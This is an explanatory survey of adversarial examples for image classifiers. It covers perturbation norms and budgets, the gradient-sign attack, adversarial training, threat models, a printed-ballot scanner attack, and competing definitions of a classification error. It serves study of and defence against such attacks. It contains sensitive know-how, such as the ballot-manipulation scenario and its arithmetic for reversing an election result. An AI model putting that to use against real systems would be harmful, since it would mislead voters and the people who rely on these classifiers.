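# Adversarial examples for image classifiers: the perturbation budget, the label flip and what the metrics measure

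## Image classifiers and the first adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known cases concern image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "school bus". The alteration is often too slight for a person to see, yet it changes the classifier's label. Security researchers care because people have reasons to fool face-recognition systems and malware filters. Other researchers treat the failures as evidence about what a classifier has learned. In most work on images, researchers set a limit on how far the picture may change, called the perturbation budget, and ask whether any change within that limit makes the label wrong.

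### Images, scores and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image has three values, for red, green and blue, and dividing by the largest possible value scales them to between 0 and 1. An image is then a vector $x \in [0,1]^d$, where $d$ is the number of values. Three datasets are common in the literature. MNIST holds 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with $d = 784$. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck", each 32 pixels square, so $d = 3{,}072$. ImageNet holds more than a million photographs, and researchers mostly use it with 1,000 classes. At the common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, $d = 150{,}528$.

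A neural network with parameters $\theta$ takes $x$ and computes a score $z_k(x)$ for each class $k$. The predicted label is the class with the highest score, $f(x) = \arg\max_k z_k(x)$. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as the classifier's confidence in each class. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the output fits the correct label $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the confidence in $y$. It is close to zero when that confidence is near one and grows without limit as the confidence approaches zero.

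Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss over many images, using the gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and take the gradient with respect to the image, written $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$, which has one entry per pixel value. The sign of each entry shows whether to increase or decrease that value to raise the loss, and its size shows how steeply the loss changes. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training networks, takes about as much computation for this gradient as for the parameter gradient.

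The decision boundary between "cat" and "dog" consists of the images for which the classifier gives the two labels equal scores. An attack succeeds by altering an image so that it crosses this boundary.

### The standard definition

Take an image $x$ with correct label $y$, a budget $\varepsilon$, and a norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert$, which is a rule that gives any perturbation $\delta$ a single size. The image $x + \delta$ is adversarial for $(x, y)$ if

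$$\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon, \qquad x + \delta \in [0,1]^d, \qquad f(x+\delta) \ne y.$$

The middle condition only keeps the result a valid picture. The other two, a budget and a label condition, define an adversarial example. Both hide choices, since someone has to pick the norm and the value of $\varepsilon$ and decide that $y$ is still the right answer for the changed picture.

One run of the classifier is enough to check whether a given $\delta$ meets the definition. Finding out whether any such $\delta$ exists for a given $x$ is hard, because there are too many to try. If each value in a CIFAR-10 image can only stay the same or move up or down by 1/255, there are already about $10^{1465}$ candidates. Any test therefore needs a search. Finding a flip proves that one exists for that image, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists, because the search may have been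 poor.

### Two optimisation problems from 2013

Attacks of this kind are older than deep learning. By 2004, researchers had shown how to get messages past the linear classifiers in spam filters, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). Two groups independently arrived at the modern formulation in 2013, from different directions.

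The name came from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They began with an expectation about vision: a change too small to see does not turn a car into something else, so a classifier that works well should give the same answer everywhere close to a correctly labelled picture. To test this they chose a wrong label $t$ and looked for the nearest image that the network would assign to it:

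$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) = t,\quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d.$$

Here $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is the Euclidean length of $\delta$. The exact problem is hard, so they solved an approximation that trades the length of $\delta$ against the loss on $t$. This worked on every image they tried, in all the networks they studied. In one figure, AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier, labels several unrelated photographs "ostrich" after a faint perturbation is added to each.

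One MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 units misclassified only 1.54% of test digits. Adversarial perturbations with an average size of 0.065 (the root-mean-square change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors in the same network. So the direction of the change mattered far more than its size, and harmful directions are rare enough that random sampling misses them.

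The other group worked in computer security. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013 and went online in open form four years later, had in mind a filter that sorts PDF files into malicious and legitimate according to the sign of a score $g(x)$. The attacker holds a malicious file and wants the filter to pass it. Their attacker minimises $g$ while staying within a maximum distance $d_{\max}$ of the original file. For a malicious file, a lower score means a higher loss, so in the notation used here the problem becomes

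$$\max_{\delta}\ L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

For images, $x + \delta$ must also stay in $[0,1]^d$, which Biggio and colleagues mention as an optional constraint. They decided against seeking a sample that just crosses the boundary, because the defender could catch it by shifting the threshold a little. They argued that a sensible attacker uses the whole perturbation budget to get a confident error. They demonstrated the method on digits before turning to PDF files. A summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) describes an image that any person would read as a 3 but that a support vector machine, a classifier common at the time, reliably labelled 7.

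The two problems nearly swap objective and constraint. Szegedy and colleagues fix the label condition and minimize the perturbation, while Biggio and colleagues limit the perturbation's size and push the classifier's output toward a wrong label. The standard definition keeps Biggio and colleagues' size limit and requires only that the label be wrong.

The groups differed more in what they meant by distance than in their formulas. For Szegedy and colleagues, a short $\delta$ was one that a human eye would miss. For Biggio and colleagues, distance represented the attacker's effort or how much the changes undermined the attacker's purpose. A spammer, for example, can replace only so many words before the message stops making sense. Some changes were ruled out entirely, such as removing content from a malicious PDF, which is not feasible. Researchers have used the same symbol, $\varepsilon$,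 for both ideas ever since.

### The panda

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the picture that made the subject famous. It shows a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from that year, labels "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Next to the photograph is a square of what looks like coloured static. Adding the static to the photograph at very low strength produces a third image, which looks like the same panda to a human, but GoogLeNet labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

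The static is the sign of the gradient. Every pixel value moves by the same small amount, up or down according to which direction raises the loss:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

In the panda's case $\varepsilon$ was 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's own input scale corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why small perturbations can have large effects. Suppose the score is a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of the image's $d$ values, with weights of average magnitude $m$. A perturbation $\delta$ adds $w^\top\delta$ to the score. If each value may change by at most $\varepsilon$, the attacker raises the score most by moving every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, which shifts the score by $\varepsilon m d$. This shift grows with the number of pixels,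 while the largest change to any single value stays at $\varepsilon$. For a 224 by 224 RGB image and a step of 1/255, the score moves by about $590m$. With random signs, and weights of roughly equal magnitude, the typical shift is about $1.5m$. This difference is consistent with the contrast between noise and attack in the previous year's MNIST experiments. However, deep networks are not linear, and the argument depends on their being nearly linear over short distances.

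The panda shows only that such images exist, but the same paper also reports error rates. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a maxout network (a type of network then among the best on that dataset) misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This $\varepsilon$ is a quarter of the full brightness range, far more than one step of an 8-bit image. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by arguing that an MNIST pixel is essentially ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty.

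### Definitions without a budget

Many definitions of adversarial examples set no limit on how much the input may change. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) describes them as "inputs intentionally crafted to fool machine learning models". Under that wording, an input qualifies if it was made to fool a model and does so, and a heavily retouched photograph can qualify as well as the panda image.

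NIST's taxonomy falls somewhere in between. The 2025 edition defines an evasion attack as one in which the adversary generates adversarial examples, which are samples whose classification the attacker can change to any class of their choosing, "often with only minimal perturbation". The word "often" means that a small perturbation is typical but not required. To illustrate evasion for the public, NIST used a drawing of an intersection where stray markings on the road lead a driverless car towards oncoming traffic, a situation in which no one would measure the change in pixels. On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the taxonomy, open for comment until 18 December, and the 2025 wording stands until that draft is final. The draft shifts the focus to attacks on AI agents, and NIST describes its terminology as consistent with the existing literature.

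Attacks on deployed systems support the looser wording. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without computing any gradients. During the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification, some of them with masks and deepfakes. Few of these would fall within a perturbation budget meant to keep changes invisible.

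Every classifier anyone has built can be fooled, so the perturbation budget narrows the question to whether any $\delta$ with $\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon$ flips the label of a particular image. That question has a definite mathematical answer, and two laboratories that agree on $\varepsilon$ and the norm are asking the same one.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An evaluation also has to state its threat model: what the attacker wants, what they know, and what they can change. The perturbation budget covers what they can change.

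An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, $f(x+\delta) \ne y$, as in the standard definition. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a particular wrong label, $f(x+\delta) = t$, as in the ostrich example. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, calls these attacks error-generic and error-specific. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so at the same budget a targeted success rate cannot exceed that of the best possible untargeted attack. With more than two classes, an untargeted success may produce a wrong label other than $t$. With only two, as in the PDF filter, the two kinds of attack are the same.

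An attacker with white-box access can see everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute $\nabla_x L$ directly. An attacker with black-box access can only query the model, which means submitting an image and seeing either the scores for all classes or just the final label. According to NIST, recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker may also have partial knowledge, for instance of the architecture but not the parameters.

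Hiding a model's parameters gives only limited protection. Biggio and colleagues had already described an attacker who collects similar data, labels it by querying the target, trains a substitute classifier and attacks that. The method works only if adversarial examples made for the substitute also fool the target. In the MNIST experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, some examples did transfer between models. Digits altered to fool a network with 200 units per layer also fooled one with 100 units per layer 20.3% of the time, compared with 6.6% in the opposite direction. White-box access is the less realistic assumption for most deployed systems, but evaluators still prefer it because it tests a model against the worst case, and a defence that holds there does not depend on keeping the model secret.

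### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train on the attacks. In its general form, adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss low even at the worst perturbation in the budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over labelled images. The inner maximum is the problem of Biggio and colleagues, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. In practice, a program searches for a damaging $\delta$ for each image in a batch, then updates $\theta$ on the perturbed images with their original labels. It repeats this with the next batch, so each new set of attacks targets the updated model.

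For a linear classifier with two classes, $y = \pm 1$, and a limit of $\varepsilon$ on the change to each pixel, the inner problem of finding the worst perturbation has an exact solution if one ignores the edges of the valid pixel range. The worst perturbation lowers the margin $y(w^\top x + b)$ by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues applied this perturbation with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ to a classifier that tells 3s from 7s, and its error rose from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks have no such formula, so adversarial training has to rely on the perturbations that a search finds, and a weak search prepares the model only for weak attacks.

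Their version of adversarial training used the one-step attack from the panda example and gave equal weight to the loss on clean and perturbed images. On MNIST it cut the maxout network's error on perturbed digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on random changes of the same size, adding or subtracting $\varepsilon$ at each pixel. The error was still 86.2%, which is good evidence that the improvement came from searching for the perturbations. But the 17.9% was measured against the same one-step attack used in training, and a better search could only raise it. The trained network's average confidence on the perturbed digits it still got wrong was 81.4%.

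Madry and colleagues later developed adversarial training with a stronger, iterated search, and NIST counts it among the three classes of defence that have held up. It takes a lot of computation because every update includes an attack. It also usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, although in the first MNIST experiments the error on those images fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

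## The perturbation budget: how a small change is measured

A norm turns the 3,072 separate changes to a CIFAR-10 photograph into the single size that the budget $\varepsilon$ limits. Work on images uses four:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \ne 0\}, \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

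The L0 size is the number of values that change. (Strictly, it is not a norm, because doubling $\delta$ leaves it the same, but researchers treat it as one.) With an L0 budget of 30, an attacker may repaint ten pixels in any colour and must leave the rest alone. Some papers count pixels instead of values, which gives the same attack a size of 10. An L∞ budget of $\varepsilon$ lets every value in the picture change, but none by more than $\varepsilon$, and the result is faint static like that in the panda picture.

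L1 and L2 budgets both limit a total, so the attacker can choose between a few strong changes and many weak ones. For the same L1 total, a few strong changes use up far more of an L2 budget than many weak ones, because L2 squares each change before adding. Changing one value by 0.5 gives an L1 size of 0.5 and an L2 size of 0.5. Changing 100 values by 0.005 each gives the same L1 size but an L2 size of 0.05.

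### The standard budgets and what they permit

Most benchmark results come from AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that researchers run at one reference budget per norm. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives these budgets for the two main datasets. The table adds how much each pixel value changes if the attacker spreads the budget evenly over the whole image.

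| Norm | CIFAR-10 budget | Spread evenly | ImageNet budget | Spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 8/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 | 4/255 |
| L2 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 3.0 | 2.0/255 |
| L1 | 12 | 1.0/255 | 40 | 0.07/255 |

AutoAttack has no L0 version, and no L0 budget has the same standing.

The three CIFAR-10 budgets allow different sets of images. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255, the most that L∞ allows, has an L2 size of $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255 \approx 1.74$, over three times the L2 budget, and an L1 size of about 96, eight times the L1 budget. An attacker limited to the L2 budget of 0.5 could move only 254 of the values by 8/255.

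An L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over the image alters each value by about 2.3/255, well within the L∞ budget. If the whole change falls on a single value, it moves that value by half the full range, about sixteen times the L∞ limit. An L1 budget of 12 is enough to change nearly every value in the image by one 8-bit step, or to turn four black pixels white. None of the three sets of allowed changes contains either of the others.

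The L2 budget for ImageNet is six times the CIFAR-10 one, but an ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values, so a budget spread evenly changes each value slightly less than on CIFAR-10. An L1 budget of 40, spread evenly, would change each value by less than a tenth of one 8-bit step. It could instead change 10,200 of the 150,528 values by one step each.

Even within one norm, the budget doesn't fully determine how a perturbation is spread over an image. L1 attacks have a reputation for producing a few conspicuous dots, and in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested whether the attacks need such concentrated changes to succeed. They kept the L1 budget fixed, capped the change to any single value, and ran three L1 attacks against six standard models, without adversarial training, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. With caps of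 32/255 or less, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success, while the largest single change fell by a median of 80%. The effective number of changed values, computed as $\lVert\delta\rVert_1^2/\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$, nearly tripled.

In one CIFAR-10 case, the attack's success rate fell from 96.0% without a cap to 92.7% with a cap of 16/255. The attack has to respect the cap while it searches, since clipping a finished perturbation reduced success by up to 88 percentage points more. In a CIFAR-100 case, the capped attack did slightly better than the uncapped one, 98.3% against 97.4%. The uncapped attack could have used any perturbation the capped one found, so its search must have missed some flips. The glaring dots therefore seem to result more from how the attack programs search than from what is needed to fool these models. Shirian and colleagues used L1 budgets of 4 and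 20, well below the reference values, and adversarially trained models responded to the cap much less uniformly.

### Where the numbers came from

Goodfellow and colleagues chose L∞ in 2014 because a digital image cannot record a change in pixel value smaller than one step. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this "a reasonable but arbitrary choice", since what a viewer notices also depends on how many pixels change. Goodfellow's argument also supports a budget of only about one step, while the standard budget on CIFAR-10, 8/255, is eight steps. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review combined with a testing toolkit, traces that standard to Madry and colleagues' work on adversarial training.

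The L1 budget has varied more. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, used 2000/255 (about 7.84) on CIFAR-10, together with an L∞ budget of 4/255. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) used different thresholds, so it had to re-run its comparison at Tramèr and Boneh's. Shirian and colleagues' L1 budget of 4 is a third of AutoAttack's 12. Scionis and colleagues call evaluation at any single $\varepsilon$ arbitrary and show that model rankings change with $\varepsilon$.

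In the lecture slides *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) defends L∞ as a way to ensure that altered pictures keep their correct labels, rather than as a measure of visibility. An evaluator needs to know the correct label of an altered picture without asking a person, so a norm is useful if every change within the budget preserves the original label. Among the MNIST digits from different classes that Goodfellow compared, the closest pair by L0, a 3 and a 7, differ in only 63 values, with an L2 distance of 4.86 and an L∞ distance of 1.0. Noise that moves every value of a digit by 0.3 leaves it readable but has an L2 size of 8.4. The noisy 3 is therefore further from the clean 3 than the 7 is by L2, but L∞ correctly ranks it as closer. Goodfellow adds that L0 and L1 can do better on other examples.

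The argument for L∞ is that it keeps labels intact, but this does not determine the exact value of $\varepsilon$. In *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020) attribute the popularity of pixel norms largely to mathematical convenience. Of the 32 papers they surveyed, 27 measured visibility with a pixel norm, and each of those 27 had over 100 citations. They complain that many researchers assume, without checking, that changes small in a pixel norm are invisible. The reference budgets seem to be conventions that lasted because laboratories needed comparable results.

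### Testing a model outside its own norm

If two budgets permit different pictures, a model that resists attacks within one may not resist attacks within the other. Tramèr and Boneh proved that this conflict between the two kinds of resistance can be unavoidable, using a toy problem with two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and $d$ weak features, which are noisy numbers whose average is shifted towards the label by a small amount $\eta$.

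If a classifier relies on the strong feature, no L∞ change below 1 can reverse that feature's sign, but an L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn it from +1 to −1. If the classifier instead adds up the weak features, an L1 attacker needs a budget that grows with $\sqrt{d}$, but an L∞ attacker can shift every weak feature by $2\eta$ so that they lean toward the wrong label. Tramèr and Boneh showed that no classifier can get its average error over these two attackers below 50%, which is what always guessing the same label achieves. They present the toy problem as much simpler than real images, and they then looked for the same conflict in trained networks.

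On MNIST, a network trained against L∞ changes of 0.3 classified 91.4% of digits correctly under L∞ attack, but only 6.8% when the attacker could choose L1, L2 or L∞ for each image. The network had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which blocks many small changes at once but not one large change.

On CIFAR-10, the L∞-trained network scored 71.0% under L∞ attack and 16.4% when the attacker could choose between L∞ and L1. A network trained against L1 scored 53.1% on the same combined test. A third network, trained on whichever attack was stronger for each image, reached 61.1%. The ceiling would be 66.2% if a single network could match each of the first two against the attack it was trained on.

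Later tests found the same weakness in stronger models. Talluri took ten CIFAR-10 models from the L∞ table of RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and also attacked them in other norms. Compared with accuracy under L∞ attack, accuracy was 12.3 percentage points lower when averaged over the norms and 23.5 points lower in each model's worst norm, which was always L1. (Talluri's abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between the average and the worst norm, but the detailed results put that gap at 11.2.)

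The size of that drop depends heavily on the test. Talluri tested L1 budgets from 1 to 10 with a single L1 attack. Scionis and colleagues tested 1,000 images per model at the reference budgets with a larger set of attacks, and got far worse L1 results on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of images that six of their models still classified correctly under attack.

| Trained against | L1, 12 | L2, 0.5 | L∞, 8/255 |
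|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (Gowal) | 7.8 | 62.7 | 66.7 |
| L∞ (Rade) | 4.4 | 65.3 | 57.4 |
| L2 (Rade) | 43.6 | 77.1 | 44.0 |
| L1 (Jiang) | 51.7 | 62.2 | 35.7 |
| L1, L2 and L∞ (Maini) | 40.3 | 58.9 | 36.0 |
| L0 (Zhong) | 0.3 | 7.4 | 0.0 |

The two Rade models offer the closest to a like-for-like comparison here, because they share an architecture and come from the same research group. The L2 model scores 13 points lower than the L∞ model under L∞ attack and 39 points higher under L1 attack. The L∞ models hold up well at an L2 size of 0.5, as the conversions suggest, because a widely spread change of that size is only about 2.3/255 per value. An L1 attacker can change a single value by far more than 8/255, and L∞ training never includes changes like that.

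Models trained with the same norm can still differ widely in robustness. Of two L∞-trained ImageNet models, a recent one from Singh and colleagues kept 40.7% accuracy at an L1 budget of 40, while an older one from Salman and colleagues kept 1.9%. Under L∞ attack, the accuracies were 51.3% and 29.7%.

### Closeness and appearance

Researchers often justify a small budget by saying that people cannot see the change. In *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue that closeness in the norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two pictures to look alike.

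A change can far exceed the budget and still leave an image looking almost the same to a person. Adding 0.1 to every value of a CIFAR-10 photograph exceeds the L∞ budget threefold and the L2 budget elevenfold, yet a viewer sees the same photograph slightly brighter. A small rotation also produces a large norm, because it moves every edge a little and sharply changes the values nearby. Classifiers are vulnerable to such changes too. When Tramèr and Boneh searched through rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels, the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network fell from 95.7% to 5.9%. A person would notice a 30-degree rotation but still recognise the object.

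Sharif and colleagues ran online studies with 299 participants, using MNIST and CIFAR-10 images whose perturbations were smaller than the thresholds common in earlier papers. Participants often thought the original and altered images showed different digits or objects. In those cases, a perturbation within the budget may have changed the true class, so a change in the classifier's label is not necessarily an error.

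The evidence is good on that point but limited on whether people can see the perturbation. The pictures are thumbnails, which are hard to make out even without added noise. Naming the object is also a coarse test, because a participant can give both pictures the same name and still clearly see the noise on one of them.

One proposed fix is to replace the norm with a perceptual distance, a formula meant to match human judgements of similarity. SSIM, an older measure, compares local brightness, contrast and structure. LPIPS passes both pictures through a trained neural network and compares its activations. In selected ImageNet tests, Shirian and colleagues found that capped perturbations scored lower than uncapped ones on LPIPS and a related measure, DISTS, where lower scores indicate less visible changes.

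LPIPS can be attacked because it measures distance with a neural network. An attacker can compute gradients through that network and look for changes that barely change the LPIPS distance but that a person would see. This is possible even if LPIPS matches human judgments well on ordinary blur and noise, because the attack searches for cases where the two differ. A perceptual budget is also harder to interpret than a limit like 8/255, because what it permits depends on which network computes the distance.

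### Which attackers have a budget

A better distance would not answer the objection of Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Their group included Goodfellow, who had helped to make the L∞ test standard. They doubted that many real attackers start from a picture someone hands them and must keep close to it. Papers on defences, they wrote, had mostly studied toy games with no link to a specific security problem. They sorted attackers by what constrains them:

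- **Indistinguishable perturbation.** The attacker receives a picture and may change it only in ways that no person can detect.
- **Content-preserving perturbation.** The attacker receives a picture and may change it in any way that keeps its content, visibly or not.
- **Non-suspicious input.** The attacker may submit anything that looks like a genuine input to a person.
- **Content-constrained input.** The attacker may submit anything that carries a required content or function, such as malware that still runs.
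- **Unconstrained input.** The attacker may submit anything at all.

The standard budget stands in for the first class, but the realistic cases that Gilmer and colleagues describe mostly fall into other classes. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match wants to evade a program that recognises the broadcast. The viewers want the stream to work, so they tolerate cropping, a border or footage filmed off a television screen. The match has to remain watchable, but it need not pass for the original. A person who disguises their face to impersonate someone else has no useful starting picture, because the defender never sees the undisguised face. Attackers like these also weigh effort and the risk of being caught, which a limit on $\lVert\delta\rVert$ does not represent.

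A reasonable reply is that someone who may make any content-preserving change to a digital image may also change each value by 8/255, as long as a change that small keeps the content. A model that fails the 8/255 test therefore also fails a test that allows any content-preserving change. The 8/255 test is exact and repeatable, and models still fail it. The best of Talluri's ten leaderboard models correctly classifies 71.07% of CIFAR-10 images under L∞ attack. Gilmer and colleagues themselves accept that there are reasons unrelated to security for studying small perturbations.

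The reply works when a model fails the test, but much less well when a model succeeds. The L∞ models in the table above had improved greatly on the test they trained for, but most of their answers still flipped under L1 attack. Tramèr and Boneh's L∞ network scored 71.0% on its own test and 8.7% when the attacker could use a rotation instead. The reply also doesn't cover attackers who never touch the pixel values, such as the person in disguise. A higher score inside the ball is therefore weak evidence of security until someone identifies an attacker whom the ball describes. Gilmer and colleagues ask for at least one such example for each set of rules that researchers study in the name of security.

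### Ballots that must look blank

Election machines provide an example that comes close. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) studies how a scanner decides whether a voter has filled in the bubble beside a candidate's name. The attacker is a company that prints ballots, or someone who has broken into one. The attacker prints bubbles that look empty but that the scanner reads as marked. Voters will look at the ballot and know what an empty bubble looks like, so they must not be able to see the change. White-box access is also plausible, because US guidelines require vendors to publish how their machines classify marks.

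Mahmood and colleagues used L∞ budgets and judged for themselves which changes were visible, without a study of viewers. They considered changes of up to 8/255 invisible on a screen and changes of 16/255 noticeable. On paper they put the limit at 16/255, which gives an attacker who needs to stay hidden twice the budget.

Printing also destroys much of the perturbation. A laser printer imitates shades of grey with patterns of dots, and the scanner adds noise. Mahmood and colleagues compared 500 blank bubbles before and after printing, with a noise-removing network in front of each classifier. ResNet-20, a standard convolutional network, misclassified all of them before printing at 4/255 but classified 96.2% of the printed ones correctly at 16/255. VGG-16, an older and larger convolutional network, misclassified every bubble before printing at 16/255 and none after. Printing helped little for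 CaiT, a vision transformer, which classified 13.6% of the printed bubbles correctly at 16/255, and a linear support vector machine classified none correctly.

The classifiers' robustness to attacks on digital images did not predict their robustness once the images were printed. The results for printed images may still overstate robustness, because the attack programs had no information about the printer or the noise-removing network. An attacker who accounted for both could probably do better. However, Mahmood and colleagues trained all of these classifiers themselves, since no manufacturer had yet certified a machine under the new guidelines.

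They also calculated how often such an attacker must succeed to reverse a result. In their example, the margin is two points and 12% of voters leave the race blank. Every ballot carries an altered bubble for the losing candidate, and the scanner misreads one in ten of these bubbles. Some blank votes then become votes for the loser. Some of the winner's ballots appear to have two marks, and the machine returns them. If 30% of those voters resubmit the ballot unchanged, so that it counts for nobody, the result reverses.

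## The label flip: which change of answer counts as an error

In the ballot attack, the correct answer doesn't change, because a bubble that looks empty to a voter is not a vote. Evaluators usually assume the same of photographs when they judge the classifier's answer to the perturbed picture by the original picture's label. This works only if the perturbation doesn't change the true class.

### Three rules for an error

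Let $c(x)$ be the true class of a picture $x$. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by what they compare the new answer with:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{prediction change:}\quad & f(x+\delta) \ne f(x)\\
\text{corrupted instance:}\quad & f(x+\delta) \ne c(x)\\
\text{error region:}\quad & f(x+\delta) \ne c(x+\delta)
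\end{aligned}
$$

The prediction-change rule needs no labels, but it gives a perfect score to a classifier that classifies every picture as a frog, because the prediction never changes. The corrupted-instance rule uses the original picture's label, which every test set supplies. The error-region rule comes closest to the ordinary meaning of a mistake, but it requires the true class of each changed picture, and an attack program tries far too many for people to label.

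If no allowed perturbation changes the true class, the corrupted-instance and error-region rules count the same errors. The prediction-change rule does too if the classifier labels the original $x$ correctly.

The public benchmarks use the corrupted-instance rule. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, defines a successful perturbation by $f(x+\delta) \ne y$. According to the paper, researchers typically choose the allowed perturbations so that every changed picture keeps the label $y$, and the benchmark takes its standard budgets from earlier work on that assumption. Nobody checks the changed pictures during a run. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) also requires $f(x) = y$, so that a mistake on an unaltered picture does not count as an adversarial one.

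### A worked example on a line

Suppose a picture is a single number. Its true class is positive above 0 and negative otherwise, but the classifier labels it positive only above 0.1. The perturbation budget is 0.3.

| Move | Classifier's answer | True class | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to −0.05 | + to − | + to − | error | error | no error |
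| −0.25 to 0.05 | − to − | − to + | no error | no error | error |
| 0.2 to 0.05 | + to − | + to + | error | error | error |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | − to + | + to + | error | no error | no error |

The standard rule counts moving 0.2 to −0.05 as a successful attack, although −0.05 is negative and the classifier labels it correctly. If −0.25 is moved to 0.05, the classifier still labels it negative, which is wrong, but the rule counts no attack because the label hasn't changed. In the bottom row, the classifier is wrong about the original point and right about its neighbour, and Mu and Lim ask whether the original might then be the adversarial point.

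The miscount at −0.05 doesn't distort the final score. The picture at 0.2 should fail anyway, because an attacker starting there could have stopped at 0.05 and found a real error. The picture at −0.25 is a more serious case. It passes because no allowed move takes it past 0.1, even though the classifier makes a real mistake within the budget.

If the test pictures are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the standard rule fails those between −0.2 and 0.4, which gives a robust accuracy of 70%. The error-region rule fails those between −0.3 and 0.4, which gives 65%. Moving the classifier's boundary to 0 removes all its mistakes and raises its error-region accuracy to 100%. But the standard rule fails every picture within 0.3 of the new boundary, so it gives the perfect classifier the same 70% as the faulty one.

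Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region rule for general use partly because it is the only one of the three under which a perfect classifier always gets a perfect score. They also studied strings of random bits, where the rules can give very different results. Say the true class is positive when two particular bits are both 1, but the classifier wrongly requires 18 others to be 1 as well. Its answer is nearly always negative, and by their formula an attacker must change about ten bits on average to alter it. To produce a mistake, the attacker only has to make the true class positive, which takes about one changed bit. The prediction-change rule would therefore overstate this classifier's robustness by a factor of about ten.

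### Writing the viewer into the definition

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, proposed a narrower definition. They introduce a reference classifier $g$, which for photographs is human vision, and count a perturbation within the budget as adversarial only if

$$f(x) = g(x), \qquad g(x+\delta) = g(x), \qquad f(x+\delta) \ne g(x).$$

An error counts as adversarial only if the classifier is right about the original picture, the viewer sees the same class before and after the change, and the classifier is wrong about the changed picture. On the line, this rules out both awkward moves, the one to −0.05 and the one from −0.25 to 0.05, because each changes the true class. The faulty classifier then has adversarial errors on 15% of the pictures and ordinary errors on 5%.

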